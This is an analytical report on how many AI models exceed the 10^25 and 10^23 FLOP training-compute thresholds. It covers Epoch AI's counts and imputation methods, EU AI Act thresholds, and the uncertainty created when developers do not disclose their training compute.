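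For example, Epoch AI's imputed figure for GPT-4o is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is off by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is about 1.7 × 10^25 or 8.4 × 10^25. The real uncertainty may be larger, because the test only works on models whose compute is known. The examples Epoch AI gives are all from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, which let people download their models. The average error may be different for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose training methods are secret and may be more efficient.

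Imputation may also produce figures that are far too low, as it seems to have done for GPT-4.5. On the list of 33, the model's imputed compute is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. When Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's costs, it worked from the hardware instead, because it had better evidence about that. It estimated that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and that training took 90 to 165 days. Even the lowest of these figures, with 30% utilisation and 16-bit numbers, would give 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP. With 40% utilisation, the range is 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26. Both methods put GPT-4.5 above 10^25, but only the imputed figure is clearly below the American threshold of 10^26.

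### Why reasoning models and better algorithms make imputation less reliable

Imputation depends on a fairly stable relationship between compute and scores, and since 2024 that relationship has changed quickly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new ways of training models to reason let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same results by cutting pre-training to $20 million and leaving post-training unchanged. The exact saving is uncertain and depends on the benchmark, but if it is close to tenfold, a curve fitted to older models would overestimate a reasoning model's compute by almost as much.

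Reasoning models also score higher partly because they use extra compute when answering, which is not part of training compute. For both reasons, Epoch AI does not use imputation for reasoning models. It also decided against imputing a value for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out later than the other models it was estimating, because more efficient algorithms would probably have made the estimate too high.

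AI capability scores have risen faster without a matching rise in training compute. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. In September 2025, it estimated that most of the leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* also concludes that pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to capability, partly because of reasoning and synthetic data.

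Imputation can instead underestimate training compute if a developer uses a lot of it inefficiently. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' better algorithms. Imputation from Grok 4's scores would probably have underestimated its training compute.

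### Judgement without a number

Epoch AI gives no compute figure for the last eight models on its list. It judges that each was probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, based on how good the model is and how many chips the developer had.

Epoch AI included o1 because it is probably linked to GPT-4o and because OpenAI had enough chips. This is reasonable, but GPT-4o's own figure is imputed, which makes the judgement about o1 less certain. Epoch AI left out o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini because it thinks their smaller size probably put them below the threshold.

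The case for counting GPT-4.1 as above 10^25 FLOP is weaker. Epoch AI included it because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and because OpenAI had more hardware by then. But GPT-5 also outperformed GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI later concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-4.1's better performance is therefore not strong evidence that it passed the threshold, though it may have, since a model could use much less compute than GPT-4.5 and still exceed 10^25 FLOP.

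Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared Veo 2 with Movie Gen, which was just under the threshold, by the quality of their output, including tests of which videos people preferred. The Chinese video models Kling and Seedance also performed well. Epoch AI left them off the list after considering their performance and the chips available to their developers, but it could not confidently rule them out.

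These judgements can be very uncertain, with a model about as likely to be above a threshold as below it. When Epoch AI needed a numerical range for Sora Turbo, a faster version of OpenAI's video generator Sora, it used 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, with a 10% chance that the true figure was below the range and a 10% chance that it was above. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of that range is 10^25 FLOP, the higher of the two thresholds.

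## How many models are above 10^25 FLOP?

The latest published count is 33 models, which Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025. Epoch does not appear to have published a newer total, so the count leaves out about a year and a half of releases. Even for mid-2025, the same search supports totals from 9 to 55, depending on how much evidence is required to count a model.

### How Epoch AI searched

No public register of large training runs existed, so Epoch AI had to find candidate models before estimating their compute. It started with seven companies that it knew had enough chips for a run above 10^25 FLOP: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It reviewed their recent releases exhaustively, then looked more briefly at other developers in its database of notable models. The seven companies account for 20 of the 33 models, although Microsoft has none. Anthropic, which was not one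 of the seven, has five.

Epoch AI used test scores to find large models from less familiar developers. It checked common benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA and MATH (a set of competition mathematics problems). It also checked the leaderboards Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and HELM, which runs many models through the same tests. It compared the scores with those of three models it already placed at or above 10^25 FLOP: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Any model that scored at least as well as the weakest of the three became a candidate.

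Epoch AI also searched two leaderboards that focus on Chinese models, CompassRank and CompassArena. It looked at every model there that outscored those known to be slightly under the threshold, such as Meta's Llama 3 70B and Yi Lightning, from the Chinese start-up 01.AI. It also went through the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

Epoch AI treated models with good scores as candidates, then estimated each one's training compute, because an efficient model can score well and still be under the threshold. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, for example, has scores that suggest 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but Alibaba trained it with about half that, 7.9 × 10^24.

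The search could also miss a model whose developer used a lot of compute inefficiently. If such a model scored below all three comparison models, Epoch AI would probably have found it only by reviewing its developer directly or because it was popular on Hugging Face.

Epoch AI could not use test scores to find image and video generators, so it checked the leading services one at a time. For images, it used Stable Diffusion 3 as a reference point, which took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. It assumed that image generators that came out within a year of Stable Diffusion 3 and performed worse had probably used less compute. That assumption doesn't rule out better generators such as Recraft V3, which was near the top of the leaderboards in mid-2025. Epoch AI left Recraft V3 out because its developer probably lacked the resources for a 10^25 FLOP run. The same argument would not exclude an image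 generator from Google or OpenAI, but Epoch AI put no image generators on the list.

Epoch AI added the video models Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3 based on a comparison with Movie Gen. It also searched for audio generators, biology models and game-playing systems above the threshold and found none.

### The 33 models

Epoch AI labels each entry "high-precision", "low-precision" or "speculative". The table shows all 33 models, with compute estimates in units of 10^25 FLOP where Epoch AI gives them.

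| Developer | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | – | GPT-4 (2.1), GPT-4 Turbo (2.2), GPT-4o (3.8), GPT-4.5 (6.4) | GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Sora | 8 |
| Google (US) | – | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5.0), Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6) | Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2, Veo 3 | 6 |
| Anthropic (US) | – | Claude 3 Opus (1.6), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4) | Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0), Claude Opus 4 (15) | 5 |
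| Meta (US) | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8), Llama 4 Behemoth (5.2) | – | – | 2 |
| xAI (US) | Grok-2 (3.0), Grok-3 (46) | – | – | 2 |
| Inflection (US) | Inflection-2 (1.0) | Inflection-2.5 (1.0) | – | 2 |
| Zhipu AI (China) | GLM-4 (1.2) | GLM-4-Plus (3.6) | – | 2 |
| Mistral (France) | – | Mistral Large (1.1), Mistral Large 2 (2.1) | – | 2 |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron-4 340B (1.8) | – | – | 1 |
| ByteDance (China) | Doubao-pro (2.5) | – | – | 1 |
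| Huawei (China) | Pangu Ultra (1.1) | – | – | 1 |
| Aramco (Saudi Arabia) | – | Metabrain (1.1) | – | 1 |
| **Total** | **9** | **14** | **10** | **33** |

American companies trained 26 of the 33 models, or 79%, if Google DeepMind's work counts as American. Chinese companies trained four, Mistral two and Aramco one. Mistral is the only EU developer on the list. The American share is smaller above 10^23 FLOP, where Epoch AI attributes over half of the models to the United States and a quarter to China.

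Twenty-five of the models have a compute figure, and the median is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have figures above 10^26. GPT-4.5 would probably also exceed 10^26 if Epoch AI used its later hardware evidence instead of benchmark scores.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The study suggests using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. In mid-2025, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered two or three models on Epoch AI's list, and possibly some of the eight without figures. That is probably fewer than the suggested 10 to 20, though the number would have grown as developers trained larger models.

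### From 9 models to 55

The total depends on which of Epoch AI's labels count as good enough evidence.

| Models included | Total |
|---|---|
| High-precision estimates only | 9 |
| High-precision and low-precision estimates | 23 |
| Every model with a compute figure | 25 |
| Every model on the list | 33 |
| The list plus the models Epoch AI could not rule out | 55 |

The strictest total, nine, is a poor guide to who trains the largest models. It includes none from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which together trained 19 of the 33. These three companies also trained all ten models with speculative estimates. Six of the nine high-precision estimates are based on the model's size and the amount of training data, which the three companies generally keep secret. A count limited to high-precision estimates therefore mostly reflects which developers publish details. It also overrepresents Chinese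 companies, which trained three of the nine but only four of the 33.

The labels also don't rank models by how likely they are to be above the threshold. Inflection-2 is labelled high-precision, but its figure is the threshold itself. Claude Opus 4 is labelled speculative, but Epoch AI puts it between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is at least five times the threshold. There is therefore much less doubt that Opus 4 belongs on the list than about its exact figure, which is very uncertain. Epoch AI based the range on its view that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took roughly 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, that Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of it, and that Opus 4, as a larger model, almost certainly took more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

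The low-precision group is mixed as well. Half of its 14 estimates come mainly or entirely from benchmark scores. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $3 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million would pay for about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well below Epoch AI's figure of 3.6 × 10^25 but above the threshold.

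The highest total adds 22 models that Epoch AI believes are below 10^25 FLOP but can't confidently rule out. Some have estimates below the threshold with error ranges that extend above it. Epoch AI has too little information to estimate the others, but their leaderboard positions and their developers' resources make a large training run plausible. The video generators Kling and Seedance are in this group.

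Fifty-five is an unrealistic estimate of the total because it would require Epoch AI to be wrong about all 22 of these models and right about all 33 on the list. The true total could still be higher, since the search covered only models that developers had made public. For most purposes, 33 is the best figure for mid-2025 because it reflects Epoch AI's judgement of which side of the threshold each model is probably on. The count of released models is 32, which excludes Llama 4 Behemoth.

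### How the count grew

GPT-4 was the first model above the threshold, in March 2023. Dating each of the 33 models by its first public announcement gives the following totals.

| Date | Models announced so far | Added since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 4 |
| End of 2024 | 22 | 18 |
| End of April 2025 | 30 | 8 |
| June 2025 | 33 | 3 |

The other three from 2023 were GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, all announced in November or December. Developers announced 18 more in 2024, or 1.5 a month, which fits Epoch AI's description of roughly two a month. The pace rose to just over two a month in the first five months of 2025.

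Counting models by release date instead of announcement date would lower the totals slightly. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, so the count at the end of 2024 would be 21. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023 and made it available two months later, so the total for 2023 would fall to three.

These totals come from the mid-2025 list, so they sometimes differ from what an observer would have counted at the time. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues could identify only a few models at this level, although developers had announced 11 of the 33 by the end of March, including Claude 3 Opus, Mistral Large and Aramco's Metabrain. Epoch AI needed time to find some of these models and to estimate training compute for others. Later revisions can also move a model across the threshold in either direction, so a year-end total published at the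 time may differ from the one in the table by a few models.

### The lack of a newer total

Epoch AI's page on models above 10^25 FLOP still had the mid-2025 list in November 2026. Epoch AI's wider database grew from over 3,000 models in September 2025 to over 3,600 in October 2026, according to its description, which gives no total for models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* entries from mid-September to November 2026 and its *Our latest work*, which runs to 3 December, don't update the count either.

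The list of 33 models is out of date. It omits xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI names as the largest known training run in a summary of its findings from September 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly fifty times the threshold. The list also omits the three models at the top of Epoch AI's capability rankings in September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's recent posts give no training compute for these three, but at least one of them is probably above 10^25 FLOP.

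Anyone can make a newer count from the database's downloadable files, but selecting models with a training compute figure of at least 10^25 FLOP would miss those that have no figure. In mid-2025, it would have found only 25 of the 33 models. The description of a March 2026 copy of the files on DataHub, a site that republishes datasets, lists two further fields, "Estimated over 1e25 FLOP" and "Maybe over 1e25 FLOP". These presumably mark the models on the list and the ones that Epoch AI could not rule out, so counting by the first field would be closer to Epoch AI's own method.

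However, DataHub lists those two fields only for the file of frontier models, which leaves out many models above 10^25 FLOP. In July 2026, Epoch AI still defined frontier models as the top ten by training compute, but by October it had narrowed the definition to the top five. DataHub's row counts are also unreliable for counting models. It reports about 21,600 rows for a database of some 3,600 models, probably because it counts line breaks within the notes as new rows.

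Today's total has to be estimated by extrapolation. If developers kept announcing between 1.5 and 2.2 models a month after June 2025, the total would be between 60 and 75 by December 2026. The real number could be higher, because developers now have far more chips. It could also be lower if they have put more effort into post-training existing base models, which Epoch AI does not count separately. The 2025 projections in *Training Compute Thresholds* were even more uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007 models across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026.

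The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which could partly answer the question. The Commission's July 2026 announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, describes the duties of companies with such models but does not name or count the models.

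## How many models are above 10^23 FLOP?

In early 2026, Epoch AI's database had 491 entries for models known or thought to exceed 10^23 FLOP. The true number is higher, possibly much higher. A training run of this size costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so many companies and some universities can afford one, and nobody keeps a complete record of these runs.

### The first count

Rahman and colleagues published Epoch AI's first count on 5 April 2024, with 81 confirmed models and 86 possible ones. To find candidates, they used Papers With Code, a site that linked research papers to their code and test results. There they checked the top model on every benchmark with more than 100 results, and every model with at least a billion parameters. They also searched Hugging Face for models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads, and went through several leaderboards and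 the announcements of the largest laboratories.

To find models that the English-language press had missed, they searched in 15 other languages, reading the first 100 results for three to six AI keywords in each. The Chinese searches were among the most productive and found many models they hadn't known about. Searches of the academic literature found no models that the other methods had missed.

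The 86 possible models had too little public information for a compute estimate. Rahman and colleagues started with models from 2022 or later whose compute was unknown. They dropped any with fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion training data points, and any fine-tuned from another model. They then checked the rest by hand and removed those that had probably taken less than 10^23 FLOP, judging by their hardware or abilities. Epoch AI created this category for models such as Claude 3 and Sora, and it now thinks that Sora and the largest Claude 3 model both exceeded 10^25 FLOP, which is 100 times the threshold.

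### From 167 entries to 491

The total has almost tripled since then.

| Date | Confirmed | Possible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 81 | 86 | 167 |
| June 2024 | – | – | over 180 |
| October 2024 | 127 | 94 | 221 |
| May 2025 | – | – | at least 324 |
| July 2025 | at least 201 | 126 | at least 327 |
| March 2026 | – | – | 491 |

The June 2024 figure is from Epoch AI's announcement of its online data hub, and the October figures are from Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024). In its May 2025 forecast, Epoch AI described at least 324 models as "likely" to be above 10^23 FLOP. The July figures, which The Stack reported, add up to nearly the same number, so the 324 almost certainly includes models without a confirmed estimate.

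The latest published total appears to be from a University of Calgary student project. Malik (2026), in *CPSC 573 Final Project*, analysed a copy of Epoch AI's files in March 2026 and found 491 rows in the file of large-scale models. That file probably mixes confirmed and possible models, as Epoch AI's total of 221 did in October 2024. If the mix was the same as in July 2025, about 300 of the 491 were confirmed.

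Epoch AI was still updating its downloadable files in November 2026, so the number has probably grown. Large-scale models made up 15% of the 3,237 entries in Malik's copy of the full database. The full database had just over 3,600 entries in October 2026, so if that share held, about 550 of them were large-scale models. If the list instead kept growing by about 17 models a month, as it did between May 2025 and March 2026, it would now have about 650.

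Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) has data up to August 2026, but it is a poor basis for a world total because it counts a model once for each country where its authors' institutions are based, so adding up the country figures can count the same model more than once.

Rahman and colleagues give two different counts of models above 10^23 FLOP in 2020, two and 11. Epoch AI's later page gives a total of five by 2020, including two from 2017, so 11 is probably a mistake.

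### Which models the list misses

Models don't have to be notable to count as large-scale, so the list includes many that few people have cited or used. But Epoch AI still has to find them, and even a small model can pass 10^23 FLOP with enough training data. At six FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 7 billion parameters reaches the threshold after 2.4 trillion tokens, and one with 1 billion parameters after about 17 trillion.

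The European Commission's eight reference models include some of these small but heavily trained ones. One has a billion parameters and took 370,000 H100-hours, or 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Another, with 600 million parameters, also exceeds the threshold. Rahman and colleagues' Hugging Face search, which started at a billion parameters, would have missed the smaller model. If the developers had kept the amount of training secret, the 3-billion-parameter minimum for possible models would have excluded both. These limits were reasonable in early 2024, but they work less well as developers train small models on more data.

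Many commercial models have no technical paper. Rahman and colleagues cite the security companies Darktrace and McAfee as examples of firms that disclose little about their products. It can also be unclear whether a product has its own model. Salesforce's EinsteinGPT, for instance, might have used an OpenAI model or a custom one. Some developers may also train large models without announcing them.

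Even for the models it has found, Epoch AI often lacks the information to estimate compute. Malik's copy of the database has a compute figure for only 1,379 of the 3,237 models, or 43%. Epoch AI can still list a model without a figure as possibly above 10^23 FLOP, but only if other evidence makes that plausible.

Epoch AI also adds less prominent models late. It aims to enter major models within two weeks of release but adds others during periodic literature reviews. Malik's copy has 946 models from 2024 and 538 from 2025. It is very unlikely that developers released 43% fewer models in 2025, so many of that year's models were probably still missing.

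### Entries that EU rules would exclude

The list also includes some models that are too narrow to be general-purpose under the EU guidelines. In April 2024, seven of the 81 confirmed models were trained on audio, images or games instead of text, including DeepMind's two Go-playing systems. A few of the language models were also specialised, such as those that predict protein sequences.

By October 2024, 23 of the 221 models on Epoch AI's list were not language models. Some of these generate images or video from text, which is enough to pass the Commission's indicative test. The share that fails the test is therefore probably less than a tenth, not counting specialised language models. Removing a tenth of the 491 entries would leave about 440, but the list could easily be missing more models than that would remove.

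Availability in the EU may matter more. About a quarter of large-scale models come from China, and the AI Act doesn't cover models that their developers keep off the EU market. Epoch AI's files have no column for where a model is available, so someone would have to check each one.

### The factor-of-four warning

Epoch AI's forecast to 2030 covers far fewer models than its large-scale list, because it includes only notable models with a compute estimate. Of the 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, 156 were notable, and 84 of those had an estimate. The notability requirement therefore removed just over half of the models, and the need for an estimate removed almost half of the rest:

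324 ÷ 84 ≈ 3.9

The notability requirement excludes more models far below the frontier than near it, because small models rarely qualify on cost or performance and are slow to qualify on citations. Epoch AI therefore warns that the total number of models two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier could be four or more times as high as it projects.

The warning is based on a single comparison at 10^23 FLOP, about 3.7 orders of magnitude below Grok-3, the largest training run at the time. Requiring a compute figure probably reduces the count less closer to the frontier. At 10^25 FLOP, 25 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had a compute figure, so the requirement would have reduced the count by only about a quarter.

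The gap at 10^23 FLOP seems to have widened since. Malik found 157 models in both the large-scale and notable files, almost the same as the 156 in May 2025, but the large-scale total had risen by 167, so the notable share had fallen from 48% to 32%. The real overlap may be slightly larger, because Malik's comparison failed to match some notable models with their entries in the full database. Some recent models will also become notable later. But if about half of the 157 had a compute estimate, as in 2025, the large-scale total was nearly six times the number that Epoch AI's forecast method would count.

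The same problem will eventually affect the 10^25 threshold. If the largest training run had kept growing 4.6-fold a year after Grok-3, 10^25 FLOP would have been as far below the frontier by early 2028 as 10^23 was in 2025. Reaching that point will probably take longer, because the largest known run in September 2026 was only slightly larger than Grok-3.

### Why neither forecast works at 10^23

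Epoch AI's main projections are for 10^26 FLOP and above. Its method could also produce an estimate for 10^23 FLOP, but it would be much too low. Extrapolating past growth gives only 61 notable models with known compute for 2025, across all compute levels, while Epoch AI's large-scale list grew by 167 between May 2025 and March 2026. Some of those were older models that Epoch AI had only just found, but the difference is so large that late additions probably don't explain all of it.

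*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) publishes projections only for 10^25 FLOP and above, but it uses 10^23 to test its method on 2020 to 2023. Its median for the end of 2023 is 54 models, exactly the number of notable models in its data. The 90% interval is 36 to 128, which is wide for a year that was already over. The match is also weak evidence of the total number of models, since Rahman and colleagues had confirmed 81 by the end of March 2024 and thought 86 more were possible.

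Kumar and Manning acknowledge that relying on notable models makes their central estimates too low, especially far from the frontier. In their central case, models a tenth of the size get about a tenth as much compute in total, so there are roughly the same number of models at each scale. They took this pattern from notable models, but small models are probably much more common among all models. Of the 38 downloadable models on Rahman and colleagues' confirmed list, 86% were between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Kumar and Manning suggest correcting for this by assigning more compute to smaller models, but they say it is unclear how much more.

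Both methods also start with the compute available to the whole industry or to its largest training run, and work down to smaller models. That makes sense near the frontier, where compute is the main constraint. But the number of models just above 10^23 FLOP depends more on how many organisations want to train their own model, and how often. Falling costs will probably increase that number. Epoch AI projects that the computing speed a dollar buys will rise 1.3-fold a year. If rental prices fell accordingly, a training run that costs $210,000 today would cost about $75,000 in four years.

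### What a better estimate would need

Nobody appears to have published an estimate in 2025 or 2026 that corrects for the missing models. The European Commission (2025) released six external studies on general-purpose models that October, but they focused on how to identify, classify and assess such models.

One approach would be to take a random sample of models on Hugging Face, exclude those adapted from other models, and estimate the compute of the rest from their size and training data. The sample would have to concentrate on larger models, because those above 10^23 FLOP are rare among the more than two million on the site. In a hypothetical example, if the site had 100,000 base models and five in a simple random sample of 1,000 were above the threshold, the estimate would be 500 models, but the 95% interval would be about 160 to 1,170 because the sample contained so few. Even a good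 sample would cover only downloadable models, which made up just under half of the confirmed list in April 2024.

Another approach is to compare two lists that different people have compiled independently. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. The formula is

estimated total = models on list A × models on list B ÷ models on both

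If a second team found 200 models and 125 of them were among Epoch AI's 491, the estimated total would be 491 × 200 ÷ 125, or about 790. (The 200 and 125 are invented.) This estimate would probably still be too low, because both teams are more likely to find famous models than obscure ones.

The training-data summaries that providers must publish could help in counting models that aren't downloadable. The Commission receives no notifications for models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, but anyone could collect the summaries and count the models they cover. The count would be incomplete until at least August 2027, when the transition period for older models ends.

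## What stays unknown when developers do not disclose compute?

Most frontier AI companies don't publish how much compute they use to train a model. Threshold counts often leave out models with no compute figure, which makes the totals too low. But a guess based on test scores can put a model above a threshold it never reached. In December 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, and at least one outsider then cut his estimate of Claude's compute to about a quarter of what it had been.

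### How often the figure is missing

For 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for 44 of 70 notable base models, or 63%. Developers disclosed fewer than 44 of these figures, because some of them are Epoch AI's own estimates.

Epoch AI does not appear to have published the same comparison for a later year. In mid-2025, 25 of the 33 models on its list above 10^25 FLOP had a compute figure, but Epoch AI called the figure high-precision for only nine of the 33 (27%). In Malik's March 2026 copy of the whole database, 43% of models had a figure. These newer numbers cannot be compared with the 63% to show a trend because they cover different groups of models. The list includes only very large models, and the whole database includes many obscure ones.

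Epoch AI has extrapolated how many notable base models will have known training compute. Since 2010, the number of notable base models has grown by 12% a year, and the number with known compute by 18%. If both trends continued, compute would be known for 61 out of 88 models (69%) in 2025 and 140 out of 155 (90%) in 2030. A rise to 90% looks unlikely. OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 and the amount of training data in 2020 but withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023, and a change like that barely affects a trend line that starts in 2010.

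### Secrecy or late entries

The number of notable models with known compute has fallen slightly since 2021. Delays in adding models to the database explain at least part of the fall, and Epoch AI's highest-growth scenario assumes they explain all of it. The alternative is that developers have become more secretive.

The share of models with a compute figure is a better guide to disclosure than the number of figures. Suppose a year will eventually have 100 notable models in the database, 60 of them with known compute. If Epoch AI has entered only half of each group so far, the database has 50 models and 30 figures, and the share is still 60%. If developers withhold more, so that only 40 of the 100 ever get a figure, the share falls to 40% and stays there after the late entries arrive.

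The test isn't perfect, because compute estimates can also be late. Patel and Nishball reported details of GPT-4's chips and training time more than a year after the model came out. Still, anyone with copies of the database from different dates could try the test, and nobody seems to have published the result. Both causes probably contribute. All ten speculative estimates on the mid-2025 list are for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and more time alone won't make those estimates reliable.

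### Which way each gap pushes the count

| What outsiders don't know | If they leave it out | If they guess |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of a released model | Total too low | Often too high, if the guess comes from test scores |
| Compute used after pre-training | Total too low, because some models just over a threshold appear to be under it | Could be wrong either way |
| Models the developer never released | Total too low, if the count should include them | Hardly possible model by model |

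Guesses of a model's training compute from its test scores tend to be too high, because better algorithms and data let newer models reach the same scores with less compute. Patel and Han (2026) measured this effect on small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined training methods and data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and compared the results on a group of fairly easy tests. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell 44-fold in six years, or by almost half every year. At that rate, judging a new model by the scores of models two years older would overestimate its compute by a factor of about 3.5. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, a millionth of the EU's upper threshold, so the rate at the frontier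 may be quite different.

The compute used for reinforcement learning and other later training is harder to estimate, because developers disclose even less about it. Some indirect evidence came out in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pre-training losses of OpenAI's models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), remarking that "Labs rarely share this kind of data".

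*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press account of Kaplan's article by 机器之心, reports that GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pre-training loss, about 0.904, and that o3's was only slightly lower, at 0.902. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. Most of the improvement must have come after pre-training, but the losses don't show how much compute it took.

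The losses also matter for counting the training runs behind Epoch AI's list of 33 models. The near-identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 make it more likely that o1 and o3 build on GPT-4o's pre-training run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also share a loss of 0.279. If each group came from a single run, the list would represent 30 training runs. This evidence is only suggestive, because two separate runs could reach the same loss.

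Estimates based on a model's size and pre-training data leave out the compute used after pre-training, and the resulting errors may grow. Pachocki has proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss. Kaplan thinks such limits would push labs to train smaller base models and use much more reinforcement learning, which these estimates don't count.

Epoch AI expects the largest models of any period to be publicly known and smaller ones to be more likely to stay unknown outside the company that developed them. That assumption is less safe now. Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic has not released. The November model scored 186.3 on the capability index, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Pachocki's chart also includes an unreleased model from November.

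A count of released models should exclude all four. A count of large training runs should include any that came from a new run above the threshold, but the charts don't give their compute, and Anthropic's three could be successive stages of one run. Forecasters also measure how far a model is from the frontier by comparing it with the largest known training run, so they underestimate the distance if a larger run is secret.

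### Anthropic's December 2026 statement

On 4 December 2026, the day Kaplan's article came out, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company needs to train its models. He wrote that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including "ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Kaplan's article makes the same point. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes the article's next sentence: "In many cases they used considerably less." According to backslashN, there was also a clarification on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

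Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish appears to have named the models, given a total for any of them or fully explained the accounting. It is unclear, for example, whether Anthropic included the compute for generating synthetic training data, as the EU's cumulative total generally does. "Most" is also not very informative, because Anthropic's 2026 releases included Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which are smaller than its Opus and Fable models, and few people would have expected the smallest to take 10^26 FLOP. The phrase about pushing the frontier is more informative, because it means that a model can lead the field in 2026 without passing 10^26.

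Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which he thinks have driven most of the recent growth in capability. According to 机器之心, he considers it possible for a developer to stay at the frontier from now on without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

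A company's total compute is a poor guide to the size of its training runs. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $3 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $210 million, so one quarter's spending would pay for more than 40 such runs. Most of the money clearly goes to other things, such as serving customers and running experiments, but outsiders can't tell how much goes to each.

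Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, speculated from Anthropic's overall compute supply that the company had trained Claude Mythos with around 10^27 FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos, reproduces his guess and adds that it is roughly what the long-run trend in training compute would predict. McCandlish's statement doesn't rule it out, because Mythos could be one of the exceptions. If Greenblatt is right, Mythos took about twice as much compute as Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI knows of.

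Companies have a commercial reason to keep such figures secret. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish accepted that publishing even this much would put Anthropic at some disadvantage against its competitors, but he thought the subject had become too important to stay quiet about. Outside assessors with inside access face the same limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

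### How one outsider revised his estimate

Vladimir Nesov, who has published several estimates of training compute on LessWrong, had estimated that the Claude Opus 4 series used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He cut this to about a quarter of that in a reply to backslashN after Anthropic's statement. The table's token totals and revised compute are calculated from his other figures, using six FLOP per active parameter per token.

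| | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Pre-training compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chips (H100 equivalent) | 50,000 | 25,000 |

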